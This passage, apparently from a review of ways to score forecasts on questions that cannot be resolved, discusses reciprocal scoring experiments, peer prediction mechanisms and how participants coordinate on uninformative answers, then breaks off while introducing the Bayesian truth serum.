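The 0.5% also depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Karger and colleagues' tournament used teams of about a dozen, and a team of 12 would miss the article 28% of the time. If each person's chance of finding the article is 1% instead of 10%, even a team of 50 misses it 61% of the time. The chances are also not independent if the organiser recruits people who speak the same languages and read the same websites, because they will tend to miss the same things. Three of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey after Karger and colleagues' tournament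 said they had adjusted their forecasts because they might know something the other team did not.

Even if one person on the other team finds the article, that may not be enough, because the prize depends on the team's median, which will hardly move until about half of the members have changed their minds. Whoever finds the evidence must be able to share and explain it, and her colleagues must believe it.

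Some evidence is too secret or too dangerous to share. A virologist who knows how to make a pathogen deadlier should not describe the method on a tournament's message board, and an official cannot quote a classified report. Both may have good reasons to estimate a higher risk than other people do. Under reciprocal scoring, they would lose money by reporting those estimates unless they expected most of the other team to know the same secret.

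Evidence that persuades only a minority of the other team can have no effect on the median, even if every member has seen it. If a forecaster arrives at 10% but expects only a third of the other team to agree with her and the rest to stay at 1%, she has to report about 1% to win, however large the team is. If the organiser used the mean instead, she would report 4%, which would reflect some of her evidence.

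Other knowledge is hard to put into words. An engineer with 20 years' experience of nuclear reactors may distrust a safety report without being able to say exactly why. The other team could not find her judgement by searching for it. If that team has an experienced engineer of its own, he may share her doubts, but he would have to persuade his colleagues to trust an instinct over a report they can all read.

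## Experiments on reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters reasons to work hard but also to leave out what only they know. Karger and colleagues ran two experiments to see how people respond. The first was a randomised trial on questions that resolved within weeks, so the researchers could check the forecasts. In the second, skilled forecasters estimated the effects of policies against COVID-19, and nobody will ever observe most of those effects.

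### A trial on questions with answers

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid survey participants. They excluded 195 who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284. Participants forecast ten figures for 30 June, less than four weeks later, including the oil price, the highest temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each question they gave five values, which they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below.

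Everyone earned $5, and each of three groups also had five prizes of $100. In the control group, the prizes went to people chosen at random. In the Brier group, they went to the people whose forecasts came closest to what happened. In the reciprocal group, they went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of 17 superforecasters who had answered the same questions.

The table shows each group's median error, scaled so that the control group's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Lower is better. All the medians are negative because a few very bad forecasters raise the average.

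| Group | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error of all five forecasts | Minutes spent | Sources per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 | 1.0 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 | 1.35 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 | 2.0 |

On the main measure, the median forecast's error, the reciprocal group did about as well as the Brier group (*p* = 0.40) and better than the control group (*p* = 0.001). Each kind of scoring closed about a third of the gap between the control group and the superforecasters. The benefit looks less certain in the group averages, which give full weight to the worst forecasters. On average, the Brier group beat the control group by 0.18 and the reciprocal group beat the control group by 0.12, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance could explain the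 reciprocal group's advantage.

The second measure adds up the squared distances between the outcome and all five numbers, and here the Brier group did better than the reciprocal group (*p* = 0.03). But this measure favors ranges that are too narrow. Suppose two people both give 80 degrees as their middle forecast for New York, and the temperature turns out to be 75. Someone who gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets a penalty of 1,125, while someone who gives 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 gets only 135, although the outcome lies inside the first range and outside the second. The researchers had shown the Brier group an example in which the narrower range scored better. That group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two. Its lead on the second measure may therefore come from narrower ranges rather than better forecasts.

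### What the trial did not test

People in the reciprocal group predicted the superforecasters' answers, not one another's. They could not influence those answers, so they had nothing to gain by agreeing on an easy number. Lehmann considers the design closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring. He adds that participants may have assumed the superforecasters knew much more than they did, which would give them a stronger reason to be accurate than predicting people of similar skill would. The trial therefore gives no evidence about how two groups of ordinary participants would behave if each had to predict the other's answers.

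The researchers also told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, so participants did not have to work this out for themselves. The advice is true only if the panel is accurate and forecasters expect it to be. If participants just followed the advice, the trial measured the effect of the advice, not of the payment rule.

It is unclear how the researchers scored the superforecasters. The main text says that the five with the best Brier scores would win a prize, but the instructions shown to the reciprocal group say that the superforecasters' scores would depend on how closely they matched one another. Lehmann gives a third version, in which the researchers scored the superforecasters against outcomes and told participants nothing about it. The difference matters because a panel that expects to be scored against outcomes has a reason to find the truth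 whatever its members think of each other, and no organiser could offer that incentive on a question about extinction.

The control group differed from the other two groups in more than pay. The researchers asked its members to answer as they would when talking with friends and said nobody would contact them about their accuracy. They told the other two groups that the study was looking for new superforecasters and that winners could join future competitions. Some of the benefit of scoring may therefore come from ambition, or from being asked to take the task seriously. But a later screen told the control group that the five "most successful" participants would win the prizes. Anyone who took this to mean the most accurate had a reason to try harder, which would make scoring look less useful than it is.

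Paying only the top five can also reward gambling. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that most real forecasting contests rank people this way. A forecaster who wants a place at the top may do better with a surprising forecast than with an honest one. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions for three prizes. She won a prize 13.5% of the time if she reported honestly and 17.3% if she distorted two forecasts. They found that the gain from distorting a single forecast is much smaller after about ten questions. Karger and colleagues asked ten questions, but more than 400 people in each group were competing for five prizes, so winning would still have taken luck. Gambling would have made both scored groups less accurate,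 so it probably hid some of the benefit of scoring.

Participants also had little private knowledge to hold back, because each question came with a link to past data and the researchers asked people to spend no more than five minutes on it. The trial therefore could not show whether reciprocal scoring leads experts to leave out evidence that others lack.

Lehmann also describes a 2018 experiment by Court and colleagues, in which people forecast the box-office takings of Australian films and earned more for being close to the median forecast. Their forecasts were better than random guesses. The same people were much more accurate when the researchers scored them against actual takings, but those forecasts were for different films, which may have been easier to predict.

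### Thirteen policies against COVID-19

For their second study, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records. The forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, first as things stood and then if the government immediately imposed each of 13 policies. Eleven were single measures, such as a federal mask mandate, and two were bundles of three measures each. The forecasting lasted two weeks. The forecasters worked alone for the first four days, then could see their own team's median and use its message board. Reciprocal scoring determined their bonuses.

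The teams ranked the policies in a similar order. Their rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. This correlation and the teams' estimates of each policy's effect are based on the middle forecasts. The correlation was 0.60 at the 25% point and 0.74 at the 75% point, so the teams agreed less about how well or badly things might go. Across both teams, forecasters expected the most from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent none that year.

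Karger and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that reciprocal scoring can produce stable estimates. But they had no comparison teams that were paid a flat fee or competed for a prize based on something else. Skilled people who read the same research might have agreed just as closely without reciprocal scoring.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two teams can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the true effect of a policy is θ, both teams make the same error *s*, and each also makes an error of its own, *a* or *b*. The gap between their estimates is

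(θ + *s* + *a*) − (θ + *s* + *b*) = *a* − *b*.

The shared error *s* cancels out, so its size would not affect how closely the teams agreed. Forecasters in both teams drew on published epidemiological models, clinical research and the news, so they had many opportunities to make the same mistakes.

Only the study's forecasts of total deaths have a known answer. For 2020, the median forecast was about 280,000, and the United States reported nearly 379,000. The forecasters had given a 5% chance to more than 450,000, so the outcome was within the range they thought plausible. They did worse on 2021. Their median forecast was 110,212, and they gave only a 5% chance to more than 300,000 deaths for the whole year, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 by 29 September.

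These misses do not show that the forecasters were careless. Karger and colleagues note that other projections for 2020 were similar as late as September, and two outcomes from one pandemic are little evidence of anyone's skill. Still, the misses affect the policy estimates, because the number of lives a measure can save depends on how many people would otherwise die. Forecasters who expected about a third of the deaths the country later reported for 2021 would probably also have underestimated the benefits of measures that worked.

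Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with later research on the pandemic. The forecasters ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second least useful, and a study of 114 areas in Europe also found that restricting large gatherings had little effect. They ranked the stay-at-home order as the most useful single measure, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that their version was stricter than many of the actual American orders and recommendations. That may well be true, but definitions differ in every comparison of this kind, and if those differences can explain a mismatch, then a match is only weak support for the ranking.

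### What forecasters reported beside their beliefs

In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and they estimated an average difference of 15% between their forecasts and their beliefs.

Forecasters could give more than one reason for departing from their beliefs. Besides the three who thought they might have information the other team lacked, four thought the other team might be biased in a particular direction, and five thought they could spot patterns in how forecasters would answer. The most common reason, which seven gave, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong.

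This last reason suggests a problem with using large teams to reduce herding. Private knowledge can reach the other team's median only if team members share their evidence. But once they can see their own team's median, they can simply copy it, because it is likely to be close to the other team's. Hiding the median might help, though forecasters could still estimate it from the discussion.

Departures of 15% are small, since a forecaster who believed 1% would report 0.85% or 1.15%. But these teams largely agreed, so forecasters had little to gain by moving further. Someone who believes that extinction is 10% likely and expects the other team to say 1% has a much stronger reason to report something other than her belief.

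### An experiment on unlikely events

Neither of these two studies asked for the probability of a rare event. Atanasov and colleagues did in *Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (2025), the experiment in which proxy scoring performed about as well as the Brier score. Lehmann's review does not report how much better either method did than simply asking. The result also does not show how two teams would behave under reciprocal scoring.

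Proxy scoring could be useful for rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 1% and another says 0%. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score 99 times out of 100, because the event usually does not happen. If the crowd's forecast is close to 1%, the first forecaster gets the better proxy score every time. But if the crowd's forecast is below 0.5%, the second forecaster does, and asking more questions on which the crowd has the same bias would not correct the error.

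Atanasov and colleagues also tested ways of entering a forecast. One was a menu, where people work through a list of either-or choices instead of typing a number. Lehmann reports that menus took twice as long as methods such as text boxes, and that more menu users dropped out during the study. The extra time could be a serious problem in a long tournament about extinction, where organisers already struggle to keep people interested.

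### Finding skilled forecasters before questions resolve

Agreement-based scores can also help identify good forecasters. According to Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than intelligence or any other factor, but a track record takes time to build. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that organisers who have the resources start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the best 2%. Many organisers cannot do this, especially if their questions take years to resolve.

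Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023), in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, combine a forecaster's score against the outcome on resolved questions with a score against the crowd on unresolved ones. They used data from two past tournaments to test how well this combined score predicted forecasters' accuracy once all the questions had resolved. Lehmann reports that it predicted final accuracy better than the record on resolved questions alone, at any point in the tournament. The advantage was largest early on and shrank as more questions resolved.

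The crowd-based part of the score hardly predicted accuracy in one tournament but predicted it extremely well in the other, where for much of the time it did better than the record on resolved questions. Lehmann notes that the paper does not explain the difference. Without an explanation, an organiser cannot tell in advance which of the two a new tournament will resemble, and a tournament about extinction would not produce the outcomes needed to find out.

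Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used agreement-based scores to improve a crowd's forecast. In each of 14 sets of past forecasts, they ranked the forecasters by how their answers compared with other people's, without using outcomes. For each question they then averaged the forecasts of the top 10% of forecasters, or of the top ten people if that was more. They did this with five scoring methods, including the proxy scores described earlier. All five gave more accurate results than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts, and they found no significant difference between the five. Wang and colleagues call the improvement significant and consistent, while Lehmann describes it as slight and present in many of the datasets.

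*Intersubjective accuracy*, or how well a person predicts other participants' forecasts, can also identify skill. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that small groups and even single forecasters chosen in this way later forecast nearly as accurately as much larger crowds. The same approach seems to work for AI systems. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* scores language models against the combined forecasts of other models and finds that these scores correlate strongly with scores based on real outcomes.

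Agreement can reveal skill because people's separate errors tend to cancel out in a crowd. If the crowd's forecast is close to the truth, people whose forecasts are usually close to the crowd's are accurate too. This fails when the crowd shares an error. Suppose the true probability of an event is 1% and the crowd says 6%. Measured against the crowd, a forecaster who says 1% gets a squared-error penalty of 0.0025, while one who says 9% gets only 0.0009. Selecting people by agreement would then favor the worse forecaster.

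Most of these tests, like the one on Good Judgment Project data, are limited because nobody was paying the forecasters to agree. This also matters for choosing a panel. An organiser choosing people from an ordinary tournament can reasonably treat closeness to the crowd as a sign of skill. But once forecasters know that closeness wins them a place on the panel, those who want a place have a reason to copy the crowd.

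## Peer prediction and the problem of coordinated answers

Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with other people's forecasts, so a forecaster with unusual evidence may do best to leave it out. *Peer prediction* instead uses each person's answer to predict what somebody else will answer, and pays according to how good that prediction is. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser devised it for reviews of products, papers and funding proposals.

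"Eliciting Informative Feedback: The Peer-Prediction Method" (2005) gives the example of a buyer on eBay who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if eBay paid for matching reviews, she would hide her complaint. Under peer prediction she can earn more by reporting it, because her payment depends on whether her review made the next buyer's easier to predict, not on whether the two match.

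### Turning an answer into a prediction

Suppose the world is either dangerous or safe, with equal probability. In the dangerous world 60% of people see evidence of high risk, and in the safe world 20% do. Everyone else sees evidence of low risk. The participants and the organiser know these figures, but nobody knows which world they are in. The organiser asks one participant, Ines, whether her evidence is "high" or "low".

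Overall, 40% of people see high evidence. If Ines sees it, the dangerous world becomes three times as likely as the safe one, so she expects 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of the others to have seen it too. If she sees low evidence, the dangerous world has probability one third, and she expects 33% of the others to have seen high evidence.

Ines only has to say "high" or "low". The organiser does this arithmetic, turning her answer into a forecast of what another participant, Omar, will say. "High" becomes a 50% forecast that Omar says "high", and "low" becomes a 33% forecast. The organiser scores that forecast against Omar's answer using a proper scoring rule, here the logarithmic rule. The table shows Ines's expected score if Omar is honest.

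| Ines's evidence | If she says "high" | If she says "low" |
|---|---|---|
| High | −0.693 | −0.752 |
| Low | −0.693 | −0.637 |

She gets the better score in both rows by answering honestly. With high evidence, she expects Omar to say "high" only half the time, so a prize for matching him would give her no reason to prefer either answer. Peer prediction gives her a reason to say "high", because that answer leads the organiser to the same forecast of Omar's answer that she would have made herself.

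The scores are negative, but the organiser can add a constant and multiply the result by any positive number without changing which answer is best. Miller and colleagues use the multiplier to pay for effort. If Ines skips the research and says "low", the more likely answer, her expected score is −0.683, compared with −0.659 if she does the research and reports honestly. The gain is 0.024, so the multiplier must be more than $4,200 per point to cover research that costs her $100. Her payment for saying "low" would then vary by about $2,900 depending on Omar's answer.

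### What the organiser has to know

Waggoner and Chen showed that no scheme can guarantee more than common knowledge without assumptions about who knows what, and this applies here as well. Peer prediction makes such assumptions, and the organiser must know how likely each world is and how often each kind of evidence turns up in it. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from past ratings, for instance by grouping products by their share of favourable reviews, but no such record exists for human extinction.

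Whether honesty is Ines's best strategy also depends on whether she agrees with the organiser's figures. In the example, her best answer is "high" if she expects more than 41.5% of the others to say "high", and "low" otherwise. Suppose she has seen a classified report that points to high risk, and thinks hardly anyone else has seen similar evidence. If she expects only 35% of the others to say "high", her best answer is "low", despite the report. This is the herding described earlier, which the payment rule was meant to prevent.

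One remedy is to let people state their beliefs about how others will answer, preferably before they see the evidence. Even then, a participant may know something that the questions do not ask about. Miller and colleagues imagine a panel of economists and computer scientists judging funding proposals. An economist who knows some computer science may like a proposal but suspect that the computer scientists will not. If the organiser asks only for her own opinion, she has a reason to report one closer to theirs. Miller and colleagues suggest asking panel members to rate each proposal separately from the viewpoint of each discipline.

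### When everyone says "low"

All of this assumes that Omar is honest. If every participant says "low" whatever the evidence, the organiser always forecasts a 67% chance that the other person will say "low", and that person always does. Everyone then scores ln(2/3) = −0.405, compared with an average of −0.659 for honest participants. If the organiser adds 1.1 to each score and pays $10 per point, honest people earn an average of $4.41 and people who always say "low" earn $6.95. Nobody can gain by switching to "high", which scores −0.693 when the other person is sure to say "low". Always saying "low" is therefore an uninformative equilibrium, and it pays more than the honest one.

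Changing the payment amounts would not help. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that the problem is unavoidable with two people, one question and two possible answers. For honesty to be an equilibrium, matching the other person's answer must pay more than not matching, whether that answer is "high" or "low". Honest people sometimes fail to match, so on average they earn less than the higher of the two matching payments. Both people can collect that payment every time by always giving the answer that earns it.

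Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) write in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium of peer prediction, and they designed a version in which it is. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this version still requires the organiser to know the full common prior.

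Miller and colleagues foresaw collusion and proposed three defences. The first is to take each person's payment from another participant, so that payments add up to zero and the group cannot profit. But honest participants would then also earn zero on average, so everyone would still be better off always saying "low" and skipping the research. The second is to wait until all the reports are in, then compare each person with someone chosen at random. This can stop two friends from colluding, but not a whole group that expects everyone to say "low". The third is to look for suspicious patterns and send in an outside expert to judge the product, which can work for a product that an expert can test, such as a microwave oven.

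### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

If everyone always says "low", their answers match even when they are answering different questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use this to detect uninformative agreement. Their examples are online workers who check images for offensive content and students who grade one another's homework. A worker who passes every image without looking will agree with every other worker who does the same.

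One peer prediction scheme rewards two people for agreeing on a question they both answered, and subtracts an estimate of how often they would agree anyway. A simple version uses three questions. Ines answers A and B, and Omar answers A and C. Each earns a point if their answers to A match, and loses a point if Ines's answer to B matches Omar's answer to C. They must not know beforehand which question they share.

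Suppose the three questions concern separate risks, and the earlier figures apply to each. Honest answers to the shared question match 60% of the time, with both "high" 20% of the time and both "low" 40% of the time. Honest answers to two different questions match only by chance, 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Ines and Omar therefore each earn 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08 points on average.

If both always say "low", they match on the shared question and on the different ones, so they earn 0. If only Omar always says "low", Ines's honest answers match his 60% of the time on both the shared and the different questions, so both still earn 0. Any strategy that ignores the evidence earns nothing, whatever the other person does. With a suitable multiplier, the gain of 0.08 can compensate them for the work.

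Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium pays anyone more. They also consider "trusted" people, who answer honestly and are right more than half the time. If each question has any chance, however small, of being answered by a trusted person, then working hard and reporting honestly is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the organiser cannot tell who the trusted people are.

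One trusted participant has more effect here than Anna, the good-faith forecaster, has under reciprocal scoring, because the organiser compares Ines with a single participant, who may be the trusted one, rather than with a panel's median. But if the organiser compares her with the trusted participant 1% of the time and everyone else always says "low", her expected gain from honesty is 0.0008 points instead of 0.08, so the prize would have to be a hundred times as large to pay for the same work.

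### Questions with more than two answers

Dasgupta and Ghosh covered only yes-or-no questions. When there are more than two possible answers, people can gain by lumping similar ones together. Suppose forecasters can give a risk a probability of 1%, 2% or 10%, and those who privately favour 1% are often paired with others who favour 2%. The table shows how often each combination of private views occurs in 36 pairs of forecasters.

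| First forecaster | Second: 1% | Second: 2% | Second: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2% | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 10 |

When forecasters answer honestly, their answers to the same question match in 22 of 36 pairs, or 61% of the time, and their answers to different questions match a third of the time. They earn the difference, 0.28. If everyone who favours 2% says 1% instead, these rates rise to 89% and 56%, and the forecasters earn 0.33. They therefore do better by hiding whether they favour 1% or 2%.

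Shnayder and colleagues solved this with a scheme called *Correlated Agreement*. It also gives a point for two different answers if they occur together on the same question more often than they would by chance. In the example, 1% and 2% count as a match, while 10% matches only itself. Honest forecasters then earn 0.33, the same as those who lump the two lower answers together, so lumping no longer gives an advantage.

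Shnayder and colleagues prove that under Correlated Agreement, no strategy earns a higher reward than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the evidence earns less. They call this guarantee *informed truthfulness*. Other strategies that use the evidence can still earn as much as honesty. In the example, a forecaster who believes 1% loses nothing by reporting 2%. For questions about extinction, that difference may be most of what a policy-maker wants to know.

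How often this matters depends on the subject. The researchers examined 325,523 marks that students gave one another on 104 questions in 17 online courses. Simple matching was safe for only about a third of the questions with three possible marks, and for none of those with four or five, because neighbouring marks tended to occur together. Correlated Agreement could tell all the marks apart on about half of the 104 questions. The researchers also prove that for some patterns of evidence, no scheme of this type can reward honesty strictly more than every other strategy, even if its designer knows the pattern fully.

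### Swapped labels

Suppose everyone in the example with two answers says "low" after seeing high evidence and "high" after seeing low evidence. Their answers match as often as honest answers would, both on the shared question and across different questions, so they still earn 0.08. The payment depends only on which answers occur together, so no scheme of this kind can distinguish this group from an honest one.

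Shnayder and colleagues regard this as a minor problem, because people would have to coordinate on a swap that earns them nothing. That seems right for "high" and "low", but a milder form of the problem is easier to imagine with probabilities. If everyone reported a tenth of what they believed, and the organiser worked out from the reports which answers go together, the payments would be the same as for honest forecasts. Forecasters who feared sounding alarmist could settle into this habit without discussing it. The proofs assume that participants care only about payment, so they do not cover people who have another reason to prefer low numbers.

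### Paying for information

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck's *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) gives a general explanation of why subtracting chance agreement works. It treats each person's answers as carrying information about other people's answers. Lying, guessing or lumping answers together cannot increase that information, so a scheme that pays people according to how much of it their answers carry never pays more for dishonesty.

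The standard measure is *mutual information*, which is how much better one can predict Omar's answer after hearing Ines's. In the example, someone who knows only that 40% of people say "high" gets an average logarithmic score of −0.673 for predicting Omar's answer. Someone who also knows Ines's honest answer gets −0.659. The mutual information is the difference, 0.014. If everyone says "low", Omar's answer is certain before Ines speaks, so the mutual information is zero. The original peer prediction went wrong by paying people for a good prediction even when they had only made the answer easy to predict.

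*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* describes two families of such measures, and Shnayder and colleagues note that earlier schemes correspond to particular measures. Some of the new schemes are *dominantly truthful*, meaning that no strategy beats honesty, whatever the other participants do. But honest answers earn nothing if the others' answers carry no information, so a participant who expects uninformative answers has no reason to do the research.

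### How many questions the schemes need

Shnayder and colleagues' method needs only two people and three questions if the organiser already knows which pairs of answers tend to occur together. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) lowers the minimum to two people and two questions, but honesty is then strictly best only if no two answers have the same pattern of matches. The 1% and 2% answers above do not meet this condition.

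An organiser who doesn't know which answers go together has to infer it from the participants' reports. Shnayder and colleagues split the questions at random into two halves and use the reports on each half to decide what counts as a match in the other, so nobody can change the rule that applies to her own answer. The number of questions that guarantees a given precision grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so doubling the answers requires eight times as many questions. Forecasts in whole percentage points, which have about a hundred possible answers, would therefore need many questions.

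With more questions, the payment also depends less on luck. In the example, honest answers earn an average of 0.08 points per shared question, but the score on each one is 1, 0 or −1. Ines would need to share about 300 questions with other people before she could be almost certain of a positive total.

The questions must also look alike to forecasters before they do any research, as photographs to be labelled do. Questions about pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence don't, because forecasters already know that some risks are larger. If both forecasters say "high" about artificial intelligence and "low" about asteroids without doing any research, they can earn money for what everyone already knew. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) deals with this by using many people's answers to each question to estimate which answers tend to occur together on that question. It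 also covers related questions, such as whether a restaurant serves alcohol and whether it serves wine. This method requires many participants as well as many questions.

### Agreeing on an easy clue

People can coordinate in subtler ways than always saying "low". For example, they can base their answers on something that varies from one question to the next and takes little effort to find. Shnayder and colleagues mention students who grade essays by their length, and workers who classify photographs by the colour of the top-left pixel.

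In the example with two answers, suppose a well-known survey rates 40% of the risks as "high", and everyone copies it. Their answers always match on the shared question and match 52% of the time on different questions, so everyone earns 0.48 points, six times as much as honest people who rely on their own evidence. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't remove this advantage, because copied answers vary from question to question just as informed ones do.

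Copying can earn more than honest reporting even if everyone else is honest. Ines's own evidence points to the correct world 70% of the time on average. If the survey does better than that, it also better predicts what other people will have seen, so she earns more by repeating it than by reporting what she found. Shnayder and colleagues show that people do not gain by abandoning honest work if the intended evidence produces more agreement beyond chance than any alternative clue could. This condition is plausible when the alternative is the colour of a pixel, but much less so for forecasts of extinction, where the alternative is a published number that everybody has read. Spot checks, in which the organiser verifies a few answers at random, are one solution when the truth is available.

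### Trick or treat

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues turned peer prediction into a game to see whether people would find the better-paid false answers. Players imagined they were children at Halloween, visiting a house that was equally likely to be type A or type B. House A gave out M&M's 20% of the time and gummy bears otherwise, while house B gave out M&M's 70% of the time. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown could not check, and paid each player according to what all of them said.

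The researchers recruited players through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and 1,988 people took part in the main experiment. Players had to pass a quiz on the rules before they could start. Most played in fixed groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk to one another, but they saw a summary of the group's earlier answers. Everyone received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average winnings per round, which could be from 10 cents to $1.50.

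The four versions of peer prediction used different payments. The last two follow a method Jurca and Faltings published in 2009. An organiser can make it unprofitable for the whole group to give the same answer if there are at least four participants and the payments depend on everyone's answers.

| Version | Players | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that settled on a false pattern | Games that ended with everyone honest |
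|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | about 46% on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| 2 | 3 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| 3 | 4 | $0.90 | $0.80, and any player gains by switching | under 5% on a three-to-one split | none |
| 4 | 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% on M&M's | none |

In version 1, only 8% of games began with everyone claiming M&M's. About a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to it during the game. Version 2 paid the same for either false answer, which the researchers hoped would make it harder for players to agree on one. But gummy bears were slightly more common, turning up 55% of the time, and several players wrote afterwards that they had settled on gummy bears for this reason. Forecasters trying to agree on an answer about extinction would have a more obvious clue.

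Removing the profitable false answers in versions 3 and 4 stopped most groups from settling on one, but it did not make players honest. More than half of the players in version 3 claimed one sweet or the other almost at random, perhaps because the payment table was too complicated for them to find a better strategy.

In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds were honest throughout, compared with about 15%, 20% and 16% of players in versions 1, 3 and 4. These shares give a fairer comparison than the last column of the table, which counts a game only if every player in it was honest. Even if two thirds of the players in version 1 had been honest, only about 30% of the groups of three would have counted.

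### How far the experiment carries over

The experiment is strong evidence that people can find a false answer that pays better without talking to each other. It is weaker evidence that peer prediction makes people less honest than a flat fee does. Players on the flat fee had nobody to coordinate with and saw nobody else's answers, so the two groups differed in more than how they were paid. The instructions also told players that they were free to claim either sweet. The researchers included this because workers on Mechanical Turk often expect a penalty for wrong answers.

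Gao and colleagues point out that honesty took their players no effort, since the sweet was on the screen. Lehmann makes the same criticism and adds that the game made coordination unusually easy. A forecaster has to spend hours on research to form an honest forecast, and a flat fee gives her no reason to do that work. Peer prediction might therefore look better in a forecasting tournament than it did in this game. But forecasters who always give the same answer can skip the research, so coordination would also be more tempting.

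The same groups also played together for many rounds, so they could learn each other's habits. Gao and colleagues suggest reshuffling the players every round. A tournament that asks each question once would give people less practice, though they may already know what other forecasters tend to say.

Other evidence is mixed. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Faltings, Pu and Tran in which uninformative answers did not seem to be a problem, but participants had many possible answers to choose from, which makes it harder to settle on the same one. Shnayder and colleagues also describe a computer simulation in which participants gradually adopt whatever strategy pays best. Honesty was much more stable under schemes that make it the best-paid strategy. This supports the idea behind subtracting chance agreement, but it does not show that people would understand the payments well enough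 to respond to them.

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) builds on Correlated Agreement to reward participants in federated learning, in which several parties train one AI model together without pooling their data. Researchers have also used peer prediction to evaluate language models, by checking how well one model's answers help predict another's. This is a poor test of how paid forecasters behave, because a language model has no use for the money and responds to the scores only if someone trains it on them.

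The closest attempt to apply Correlated Agreement to forecasting is a 2020 study by Mandal and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk and, in one group, based rewards partly on outcomes and partly on a version of Correlated Agreement. They concluded that this mixture would probably suit long-run questions best because it kept people more engaged. Lehmann calls this conjecture dubious because the study's method had nothing to do with long-run forecasting. On average, the forecasts in every group were worse than random guesses. The researchers also compared participants' forecasts with average forecasts from an earlier tournament that had rewarded accuracy. Participants therefore had no one to coordinate with, so the study could not test whether subtracting chance agreement prevents coordination.

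## The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction works only if the organiser already knows how common each kind of evidence is, and the schemes that subtract chance agreement need many similar questions. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method that needs neither. Under the *Bayesian truth serum*, each respondent answers one multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer, which is called a *meta-prediction*. The method uses these predictions in place of the probabilities that the organiser doesn't know.

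### The two-part score

A respondent gets an *information score* for the answer she chose:

ln(*x* / *y*)

Here *x* is the share of people who chose that answer, and *y* is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it (the *n*th root of the product of *n* predictions). The score is positive if the answer is more common than the group predicted, and negative if it is rarer.

She also gets a *prediction score*. For each possible answer, the organiser multiplies the actual share *x* by ln(*p* / *x*), where *p* is the share she predicted, and adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores less. This score works like the logarithmic rule, so she does best by stating the shares she expects.

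In the earlier example, two worlds are equally likely, and 60% of people see high evidence if the world is dangerous and 20% if it is safe. Ines, who has high evidence, predicts that 50% of the others will say "high", while people with low evidence predict 33%. The table shows the information scores in a large group of honest people.

| World | Share who say "high" | Group's prediction for "high" | Score for "high" | Score for "low" |
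|---|---|---|---|---|
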